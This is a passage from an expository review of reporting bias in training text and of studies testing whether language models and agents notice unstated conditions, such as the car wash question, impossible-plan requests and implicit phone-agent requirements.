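| LAION | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Molmo | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

These shares are probably somewhat low, because the keywords miss wordings such as "behind". But the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions, more than all the keywords for position, absence and time combined.

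The instructions behind each collection explain some of the differences. COCO's writers were told not to describe what might have happened in the past or future. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo called for numbers and positions, but GPT-4 wrote much of the LLaVA-1.5 text and often got these details wrong. Number words appear in 12.4% of that collection, but only about half of them correctly count something in the image.

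Kamath and colleagues then tested whether models could use such information, mostly by having them choose the right caption for an image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

| Model | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP (ViT-H/14) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
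| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.0 | 87.8 | 49.0 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.4 | 92.3 | 42.0 | 83.5 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| People | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. They are more useful for comparing models whose training data is public. OpenCLIP, which learned from LAION, did worse than guessing on absence because it ignored the word "not". Molmo had the most training text about numbers and absence, and did better on both than the other two models with public data. However, OpenCLIP beat LLaVA-1.5 at counting despite having far less training text about numbers, though the counting test used images from OpenCLIP's own training collection.

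More data of the same kind did not solve the problem. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 versions of OpenCLIP that differed in size and amount of training. Larger versions were no better at position or time, and the error rate on absence stayed at about 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computing. Adding captions translated from other languages lowered the scores for position, number and time, and left the score for absence below chance.

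Changing the instructions worked much better. Kamath and colleagues had crowdworkers caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four different instructions. Captions had to contain at least eight words, with no maximum. The table shows the percentage of captions that conveyed each kind of information.

| Instructions | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO's, with no request for any of the four | 8 | 23 | 2 | 2 |
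| LLaVA-1.5's, asking for number and position | 17 | 38 | 3 | 0 |
| Molmo's, asking for number and position | 21 | 43 | 12 | 1 |
| New instructions, asking for all four | 14 | 39 | 52 | 44 |

Explicit requests raised the share of captions that mentioned an absence from 2% to 52% and the share that mentioned time from 2% to 44%. When people were asked for number and position, they said almost nothing about time. Molmo's instructions may have led to a few more mentions of absence, but otherwise people included what they were asked for and little else.

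Even with the new instructions, each of the two rarest kinds was missing from about half the captions. The new instructions also produced fewer mentions of position than Molmo's did. Writers with four things to remember may have forgotten one, but the difference was seven captions in 100 and could be due to chance.

Requiring longer captions drew out only some of the information that people usually omit. When Kamath and colleagues asked for at least 50 words but otherwise kept COCO's instructions, 20% of 50 captions mentioned position and half mentioned number, about twice the earlier shares. None mentioned absence or time. People used the extra words for what they were already inclined to include, much as the writers of long stories about routines used many of their extra words for things other than steps.

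Kamath and colleagues argue that the information can't have been hard to put into words, because writers supplied it when asked. That seems right, and habit is also an unlikely explanation, because the writers had the picture in front of them. The result therefore shows that instructions can overcome the first and third reasons for leaving something out, that the audience already knows it or that nobody cares. It gives less reason to expect that instructions will draw out steps people perform without noticing, since the surgeons who taught on camera left steps out even though they had been told to be complete.

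It is also unclear how much these instructions would improve a model. Kamath and colleagues could not afford to collect enough captions to find out, so they built a set of about 26,000 existing examples in which 39% involved counting, the same share as in their captions. Training on this set raised LLaVA-1.5's counting score to 54.4%, slightly above the 50.7% it reached after training on an equally large set in which 6.9% of examples involved counting.

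A statement written on request can also mislead readers who don't see the request. "The bench is not wet" suggests that somebody expected a wet bench, for the same reason that "He paid the cashier!" sounds like an accusation. A collection of such captions should therefore include the instructions that produced them.

### Writing for a machine

A person describing an activity to a friend can skip steps the friend would do anyway, but a program for a robot has to include them. For *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) asked crowdworkers to think of a household activity that starts in a given room and describe it. They then had crowdworkers turn these descriptions into programs that would make a robot carry out the activities.

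The writers built each program from a menu of 77 blocks, using an interface adapted from Scratch, a programming language for children. Each block stands for one action and has slots for the objects involved. For example, the walking block has a slot for the destination, so a writer can't leave it out. The instructions required writers to include every step, even those missing from the description.

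Puig and colleagues give the example "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa." Their program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on it, and watch. The description leaves the reader to infer both walks and the sitting down.

The 1,814 descriptions averaged 3.2 sentences and 21.9 words, while the programs averaged 11.6 steps. That is fewer than two words for each step in a typical program, too few to state every step. Part of the difference arises because the programs divide activities more finely. For example, "watch it from the sofa" becomes three steps, but a robot that needs a separate command for each step needs all three.

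The programs still had gaps. Puig and colleagues took 100 of them and asked five crowdworkers whether each was complete. The crowdworkers judged that 64% were complete, 28% were missing minor steps, such as walking to a chair before sitting in it, and 8% were missing crucial ones, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. The true share of incomplete programs may be higher, because people who check a program can overlook the same obvious steps as the people who wrote it.

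VirtualHome also includes a simulated home in which characters can act out programs, but it had animations for only the 12 most common actions. Most of the programs people wrote used other actions, so they could not run. The writers therefore never saw a robot get stuck halfway through their instructions. The additional steps came from using the blocks and from imagining a robot, and the study has no comparison that separates the two effects.

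*Machine-Assisted Script Curation* (Ciosici, Cummings and colleagues, 2021) describes the Machine-Aided Script Curator, or MASC, which suggests steps that a person writing a script may have forgotten. It is designed for people without training in language technology. The user gives the script a title and a short description, then lists its steps. MASC passes all this to GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as the start of a numbered list to continue. MASC then filters out duplicates and fragments and shows up to 12 suggestions.

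Ciosici and colleagues tried this on five scripts with 58 steps in total, all by one writer. Curators accepted 98% of the suggestions when told to accept anything relevant, but 23% when told to accept only steps that added detail or filled a gap. The writer had considered the scripts finished, so the 23% were steps the writer had overlooked or not thought worth stating.

The writer accepted more suggestions for ordering food in a restaurant and getting medical treatment than for a corporate merger, the least familiar subject. Five scripts are too few to prove anything, but reporting bias would produce this pattern, since people who have to look up how a merger works have less reason to treat its steps as obvious.

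In another trial, four curators wrote twelve scripts and saw suggestions after every step. They used a suggestion unchanged in 50 of 105 cases and edited a suggestion in another six. The finished scripts were about as comprehensive as those whose writers saw suggestions only at the end.

MASC works because people recognize a missing step more easily than they think of one, which is also why cognitive task analysis interviews get more from experts than free recall does. But GPT-2, which supplies the suggestions, learned from text, so it is less likely to suggest a step that people rarely write about. *SCI 3.0* (2024) describes a later curation tool with which people added 377 events by hand to an automatic first draft of 376.

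### Asking for judgments

A program for fetching medicine can include every movement a robot needs but omit the instruction to wait its turn. Researchers usually collect norms like this by asking people to judge conduct rather than describe it.

Forbes, Hwang and colleagues (2020), in *Social Chemistry 101*, showed crowdworkers one-sentence situations and asked them to write one to five rules of thumb for each, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." The instructions told writers to explain the basics of acceptable conduct as they would to a five-year-old, a device the makers of InScript had also used. The collection contains 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations.

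A single situation can bring out several norms. For "Punching a friend who stole from me", workers wrote that people should not steal, that it is unacceptable to injure someone, and that wanting revenge is OK, among other rules. They also labeled the rules in 12 ways, including how many people would agree, how much pressure people feel to comply and whether the action is legal. Stories about the same events would usually leave out these judgments, and film can't show them.

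However, the rules depend heavily on the situations. Forbes and colleagues took 62,000 situations from two Reddit forums, one for confessions and one where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They took 12,000 more from the advice column Dear Abby and 30,000 from a collection of short stories. About seven in ten therefore came from places where people discuss guilt, conflict or other personal problems. Such situations should bring out many norms that people break, but few that everyone follows without thinking.

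To build *NormBank*, Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) started from behaviors instead. They gave annotators a behavior and a setting, such as spitting at a dentist's office, and asked when the behavior would be expected, okay or unexpected. One answer was that spitting is unexpected from a dentist or from a patient who is checking in. NormBank has 155,000 norms covering 70,000 situations.

Asking about the same behavior in different circumstances reveals exceptions that a simple rule would miss. In an example from Ziems and colleagues, a waiter can drink soda, and people can usually drink soda while working, but a waiter is not allowed to drink soda while working. Someone telling a story about a restaurant would be unlikely to explain this.

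NormBank has two weaknesses as a source of norms. Its label "expected" covers both what duty requires and what is very likely, so it could apply to waiting in line and to looking at a phone while waiting. The annotations are also unreliable. When other people checked a sample, a majority judged only 55% of the situations to be correct. Ziems and colleagues attribute disagreements to differences in background. For example, one annotator knew that Cambodians honor their ancestors at New Year, and another did not.

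Other researchers combine every behavior on one list with every setting on another, so that no one has to choose individual situations. Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, used ratings of 37 behaviors in 15 settings, or 555 combinations. The 555 American participants each rated 50 of these from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The average was 6.43 for reading in church and 4.45 for reading on a downtown sidewalk. Few people would tell a story about either, and few researchers would think to ask about reading on a sidewalk without combining the lists this way.

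Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, collected ratings of 150 combinations from 25,422 people in 90 societies. These ratings also give some idea of what asking people adds to reading what they write. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, had four language models estimate each society's average ratings. The models estimated the differences between societies at less than half their measured size. They distinguished societies best on kissing and flirting, and worst on ordinary behavior such as talking and reading a newspaper.

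Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling suggest that people may write more openly about cultural differences in vulgar conduct. If so, the survey recovered norms that people seldom write about because the subject is dull. But the evidence for this explanation covers only 15 behaviors, and the participants were mostly students. Asking a model for a single number may also fail to bring out everything it has learned.

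People can reveal a norm without stating it. In *Where Norms and References Collide*, Abrams, Eskandari Miandoab and colleagues (2026) note that *Social Chemistry 101* lacks the norms for physical tasks, such as using clean dishes. They gave 210 people written scenes in which someone makes an ambiguous request to a robot. If the speaker asks for a mug and only one of three is clean, most people will assume the speaker wants the clean one. During cleaning, the same request may refer to a dirty mug.

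Abrams and colleagues wrote 120 scenes around norms such as serving with clean items and clearing up hazards first. The object they expected participants to choose got the most votes, or tied for the most, in only 51 scenes. They kept those 51 and used them as templates for 9,000 variations. Even in the serving scenes they kept, participants picked only the clean item in 58.6% of answers and picked it along with something else in another 33.1%. People may accept the norm but be unsure whether it determines what the speaker meant.

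### Gaps that nobody has named

All these ways of asking require the asker to know roughly what is missing. Kamath and colleagues obtained captions about time because they had already identified that captions leave it out. The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo included no request for such captions and produced almost none.

*MCScript2.0* (2019) describes a similar problem in writing questions about everyday activities. Crowdworkers who could see a story tended to ask questions that it already answered. Those who knew only its subject asked questions that were too general. To solve this, workers wrote questions about particular sentences, which were then hidden so that other people had to answer from common sense. This draws out knowledge that the remaining text does not state, but only about details that a storyteller had originally mentioned.

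Grids reduce the difficulty but do not remove it. They produce combinations that nobody would have thought of, but only from behaviors and settings that somebody listed. The 37 behaviors in the American survey include belching, whistling and doing a jigsaw puzzle, but not pushing into a line, and adding participants would not have made up for that omission.

Leaving room for unexpected answers helps more. NormBank's annotators could add their own conditions to those on the menus, and about 6% of the conditions they used fell outside the original categories. Their additions led Ziems and colleagues to create a new category for formal restrictions on who may attend or take part. VirtualHome's writers could describe an action in their own words if no block fitted, and these descriptions showed the researchers which blocks to add. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (2026) goes further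 by using everyday Danish dilemmas that call for free-form advice instead of a choice from a list. But people answering an open question can mention only what occurs to them.

Seeing a mistake can remind people of things that a question would not. In *Interscript*, Tandon, Madaan and colleagues (2021) examined scripts that a language model had written for everyday activities. In one, a person woke up but never turned off the alarm. The researchers responded with the rule "People don't leave their alarms ringing all day." People are unlikely to mention this when describing their morning, or to ask a question that would elicit it.

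Tandon and colleagues then showed crowdworkers about 400 scripts that were likely to contain errors. The workers had to identify the worst mistake in each and explain it in terms a five-year-old might understand. One script included ironing a shirt while wearing it, which prompted a warning about burns. The project collected 1,553 sets of feedback. This partly answers Searle's point that nobody could list every misunderstanding in advance, because people can instead use a machine's errors to identify the rules it lacks.

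However, readers are better at noticing absurd steps than missing ones. Someone checking a script in which a passenger fastens a seat belt, lands and leaves the plane might mentally fill in the unfastening without noticing, as Bower and colleagues' readers did with missing actions. Tandon and colleagues also showed workers a human-written script. This would help them spot steps missing only from the machine's script, but not steps missing from both.

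Carrying out the script avoids this problem, because a real seat belt will hold a robot that hasn't undone it. A simulated seat belt will do so only if the programmers programmed it to. In one of VirtualHome's demonstrations, a character sits on the toilet fully clothed. The program ran to the end because nothing in the simulation required the character to undress, and only a person watching could tell that a step was missing. Failures in a simulator can therefore reveal steps that the script's writer forgot, but not those that the simulator's builders also forgot.

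Norms are harder to discover this way, because the robot has to rely on other people's reactions. If its chance of hearing a spoken objection were 21% each time, as it was for Milgram's line-jumping assistants, it would have to cut into 13 lines to have a 95% chance of hearing at least one. It would get more evidence if it could also recognize dirty looks. The method is also unacceptable for serious norms, since nobody should let a robot take medicine from other customers' bags to see how they react.

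## Tests of whether language models fill the gap

A language model learns by predicting the next word in huge amounts of text, which gives it far more data for learning scripts than any earlier system had. It might have the same gaps as that text, because it is trained to predict what people write, and people seldom write that a passenger undid a seat belt. But it might also learn many unstated facts, because much of what people do write depends on them. A model will be better at completing "I got to the checkout and realized I'd left my..." if it has learned that shoppers pay and what they pay with.

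A model that gives a wrong answer may lack a fact or may have it and fail to apply it, and the wrong answer alone doesn't show which. For example, a model might leave payment out of a plan for a shopping trip but answer correctly when asked whether shoppers have to pay. That model has the fact, so giving it more complete descriptions of shopping might not help.

### Breathing and dying in early models

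Shwartz and Choi (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, repeated some of Gordon and Van Durme's comparisons with language models of the time. They listed actions and events ranging from things people do all day to things that never happen to most people. They then compared three estimates of how common each one is:

- its real frequency, from published US statistics
- how often the verb follows "person is" or "person" in Google's web text
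- how strongly BERT, RoBERTa or GPT-2 favored the verb as a way to complete phrases such as "The person is".

Shwartz and Choi measured how far each estimate was from the real frequencies, with 0 meaning a perfect match. Overall, the web counts were closer, at 2.94, than RoBERTa (3.08) or BERT and GPT-2 (both 3.77). The models did better than the counts for blinking and eating but worse for breathing and thinking. They also overestimated rare events such as dying even more than the counts did. BERT's most probable one-word endings for "The person" were "wins", "died" and "dies", at about 11% each. Shwartz and Choi suggest that BERT learned this from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people.

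These scores are weak evidence about what the models had learned, because a model's score for a word reflects how likely a writer is to use that word next. A model could learn that everyone breathes and still correctly predict that few writers will mention it.

Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models could predict ordinary outcomes. Given "The man turned on the faucet. As a result," one model described water running in a steady stream, but others described a fire and a spray of blood. When the models had to choose the more plausible of two causes or effects, the best was right 61% of the time, compared with 55% for always choosing the more common answer.

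Gordon and Van Durme had suggested learning what usually happens from sentences about disappointed expectations, and Shwartz and Choi also tested this idea. For a girl who finds a bug in her cereal, they had the models rate sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite." Adding such sentences improved one of five models by one percentage point and made the other four worse. The models handled negation badly. One rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, his eyes did not water. It had apparently linked onions with watering eyes without accounting for the lack of onions.

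Further training on more than a million Wikipedia sentences made the models better at guessing a missing color word, but it taught them which colors writers mention rather than which colors objects usually have. After this training, the larger versions of BERT and RoBERTa both gave green as the most likely color for a tasty banana.

Language models have since become much larger, although Kamath and colleagues found that size alone did little to help models trained on captions. More usefully for researchers, current models can give practical advice, which shows whether they account for unstated facts.

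### The car wash question

In February 2026, a question spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 meters away, should you walk or drive? You should drive, because the car has to be there. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. In a later test by the company Opper AI, five of 53 models answered correctly across repeated trials.

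The car has to be at the car wash, which is an unstated background condition. But reporting bias is probably not what misled the models, since people often write about taking their cars to be washed.

Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question with different additions to the prompt to find out what was going wrong, running each version 20 times.

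| Addition to the prompt | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| A role for the model to play | 0 |
| Details of the user's car and where it was parked | 6 |
| An instruction to set out the situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| The car details and the four-part instruction | 19 |
| All of the above | 20 |

The four-part instruction worked much better than the facts about the car, although its purpose was only to make the model state the goal before answering. This is good evidence that the model already had the relevant knowledge. Jo thinks writing out the goal, a clean car, makes the unstated condition explicit.

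The remedy worked much less well inside longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the four-part instruction on its own produced the right answer in 100 of 100 trials. Inside two longer prompts of the kind used in commercial products, it did so in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. With the second prompt, seven responses recognized that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of them recommended driving. The other four correct responses recommended driving without mentioning this requirement.

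### Impossible requests

A single famous question can't show how common the problem is, and newer models may have learned the answer from the online discussion. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, therefore wrote 1,145 requests for help with plans that could not work. The plans fail for four kinds of reason:

- A tool lacks a property the job requires, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water.
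- The setting prevents the tool from working, such as a lighter 50 meters underwater.
- The plan defies time or biology, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain.
- A rule excludes a substitute, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as payment.

Each request also includes numbers that could prompt the model to calculate something. To pass, a model has to identify the problem and refuse to plan or calculate as if the problem did not exist. The table shows results for seven of the 12 models. A few responses fit none of its columns.

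| Model | Identified the problem and refused | Answered without raising it | Recognized it but answered anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 49.4% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 23.9% | 33.2% | 42.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 59.7% | 16.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

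Eight of the 12 models passed less than 30% of the time. The clearest cases of a model not applying knowledge it had are those where it recognized the problem but answered anyway. Wu and colleagues report that GLM-5.1 did this 86.2% of the time after recognizing a problem, but their calculation leaves out cases where it recognized the problem and refused. Including those cases gives about 62% for GLM-5.1 and about 20% for Claude Opus 4.7.

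Wu and colleagues then took responses of this kind from four models and asked the questions again in other ways. When asked about the relevant fact without the surrounding task, every model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Pointing out the problem worked equally well, but only two of the models passed 90% when given a mild hint to consider whether the plan was feasible.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the models have the common sense they need but that the details of the task suppress it. The experiment supports this only when the model had already recognized the problem. They did not ask again about the requests that a model had answered without raising the problem, which were the larger group for ten of the 12 models. It would be surprising if these models didn't know that slotted spoons leak, but the study doesn't show that they do.

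The distracting numbers seem to matter. On average across the 12 models, the more numbers a request contained, the less often models avoided the trap, and this held for all four kinds of problem. But requests with more numbers might also be harder in other ways. Li and colleagues provide a better comparison, using three versions of each of 19 scenarios. Models answered correctly 70.0% of the time when the misleading detail was strong, such as a very short distance, 76.1% when it was medium, and 84.3% when it was weak.

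None of these scores measures how often models make such mistakes in ordinary use. Wu and colleagues kept requests that made a strong model fail and rewrote those in which it spotted the problem too easily. The two best models in their test date from April 2026, so newer ones may do better.

### When the condition does not apply

Every plan in Wu and colleagues' test is impossible, so a model that objected to everything would get a perfect score. The car wash question has a similar weakness, because a model could get it right by always recommending driving. Li and colleagues therefore wrote pairs of questions in which a small change removes the unstated condition. In one pair, changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right answer, because a couch is too heavy to carry.

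They had five people judge each version and kept 100 pairs on which the judges clearly agreed. Ten models then chose between two actions, seven times for each version. The measure of success, called selectivity, compares how often a model chooses the action that the condition requires:

selectivity = share when the condition applies − share when it does not

A model that always chooses driving scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that chooses it only when the car is needed scores 1 − 0 = 1.

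| | Chose the action when the condition applied | Chose it when the condition did not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| People | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

The figures for people are probably a little too high, because Li and colleagues used the same judgments to choose the pairs. All ten models applied a condition that wasn't there more often than they missed one that was. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a condition, but some of its correct answers may reflect a general preference for the cautious option.

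Models did worst on conditions like the one at the car wash, where something has to be present at the destination. They chose the right action for 73% of these, compared with at least 92% for every other kind. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tires put on a car, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average.

Pairs can also be used to test whether a better prompt helps. Li and colleagues tried three prompts on each of four models, including one that asked for a list of the conditions that the goal requires. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, and only by 0.04. Asking GPT-5.4 to list conditions hardly changed how often it caught a real condition, but it mistakenly applied conditions about five percentage points more often. Wu and colleagues had more success with prompts that told models to check whether a plan was feasible. But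 their test included no feasible plans, so they couldn't see whether those prompts also made models reject sensible requests.

Li and colleagues also looked at how seven models whose weights are public weighed the unstated condition against the distance. They varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers and calculated a score from the probabilities the model gave to each answer:

s(d) = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

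Here *d* is the distance, and the model favors walking if the score is above zero. For a trip to a coffee shop, the score should start above zero and fall as the distance grows. For the car wash, it should be below zero at every distance. Instead, the car wash scores followed nearly the same curve as the coffee shop scores, but lower by a roughly constant amount:

s(car wash, d) ≈ s(coffee shop, d) + δ

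The shift δ ranged from −2.0 to −10.1, depending on the model. Six of the seven models leaned so strongly toward walking short distances that the shift couldn't change their answer, and they switched to driving only somewhere between 200 meters and 3 kilometers. The other model, GPT-OSS-120B, got the car wash right mainly because it had little preference for walking. Its score for walking to a coffee shop 10 meters away was only 0.9, and its shift of −2.5 lowered that to about −1.6, or odds of roughly 5 to 1 in favor of driving.

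So the purpose of the trip did affect the models' answers, but only as one factor among several, when it should have decided them. Part of the shift may not reflect an understanding of car washes, since the word "car" might make "drive" a more likely answer in almost any context.

### Easy questions in late 2026

A more recent test suggests that the best models now answer most easy questions correctly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find straightforward, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models answered between 96% and 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be consistently right across repeated tries and close variants of a question.

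These scores are much higher than those for impossible requests, but the two tests cover different abilities. Only 16 of the 544 questions in Humanity's First Exam concern common sense and physical reasoning, and 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception. Both tests use questions that some model had got wrong, but Wu and colleagues also rewrote theirs to hide the problem better. Humanity's First Exam therefore shows that elementary mistakes have become rare, but it does not measure how well the same models would notice an unstated condition among distracting numbers.

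SimpleBench is somewhat closer to the car wash. Its more than 200 questions include trick questions and problems about space, time and social situations. Its makers once reported that people outperformed every model, averaging 83.7% against 81.9% for Claude Fable, but they have since crossed out that claim. The human average comes from only nine people, so it is imprecise.

Consistency matters more for a whole routine than for a single question. If an assistant handled each unstated requirement correctly 97% of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would complete a routine with 20 such requirements without an error only 54% of the time.

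### Agents and what users don't say

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether agents (models that carry out tasks instead of just giving advice) meet requirements that users expect but don't state. They wrote 205 scenarios based on actions available on an iPhone and had another language model simulate the phone. In each scenario, the agent received a request and a list of things it could check or change, and had up to 50 steps to finish.

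In one scenario, a user asks to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. Connecting the AirPods satisfies the literal request, but the phone plays different sound through each earbud, and an old setting makes the right one much louder. A good assistant would also send the same sound to both, even out the volume, and restart the podcast if these changes paused it.

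Sirdeshmukh and Wetter counted a scenario as a success only if the agent met every requirement. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, succeeded in 48.3% of scenarios, followed by GPT-5 with 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 with 39.5%. The weakest, the small model Gemma 3n E4B, succeeded in 4.9%. Partial success was more common, with GPT-5.2-pro meeting an average of 72.7% of the requirements in each scenario. Giving models more time to think improved results by at most 1.5 percentage points.

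GPT-5.1 succeeded in only 20.5% of scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 33.7%, both well below the older GPT-5. All these models are now at least several generations behind the best, so the scores are more useful for understanding the failures than for judging current agents.

To find out why agents failed, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 attempts that met only some of the requirements, focusing on cases where the agent could have found the information it needed. Agents often acted without checking the calendar or the current settings. They also turned on a main feature without turning on the settings it depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary.

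These failures are hard to classify as either missing knowledge or knowledge not applied. An agent can't learn from training text how this user's phone balances its sound. But it does need the general knowledge that people sharing earbuds both want to hear everything, which gives it a reason to check. An agent that never checks may lack that knowledge or may fail to apply it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter did not question the agents separately to find out which.

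The scenarios also include unstated norms. For example, someone who asks an agent to forward an email thread to a new supplier expects it to remove internal comments about pricing first. As with pushing into a line, nothing in the task stops an agent from breaking such a norm. GPT-5.2-pro succeeded in 47.8% of the privacy and security scenarios, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 17.4%. Half of the models did worse in this category than in any of the other three.

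The success rates depend heavily on how Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose the scenarios. They kept only those that at least one leading model passed and at least one failed. Two experts also had to agree that users would generally expect each requirement, but users from other cultures or age groups might expect something else.

The agents also couldn't ask the user questions. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose this rule because people often want an assistant to work without interrupting them, and they suggest separately testing the ability to ask good questions. A human assistant with the email thread might ask whether the supplier should see the pricing comments. An agent allowed to ask questions could do the same, but only if it first noticed that the comments might be a problem.
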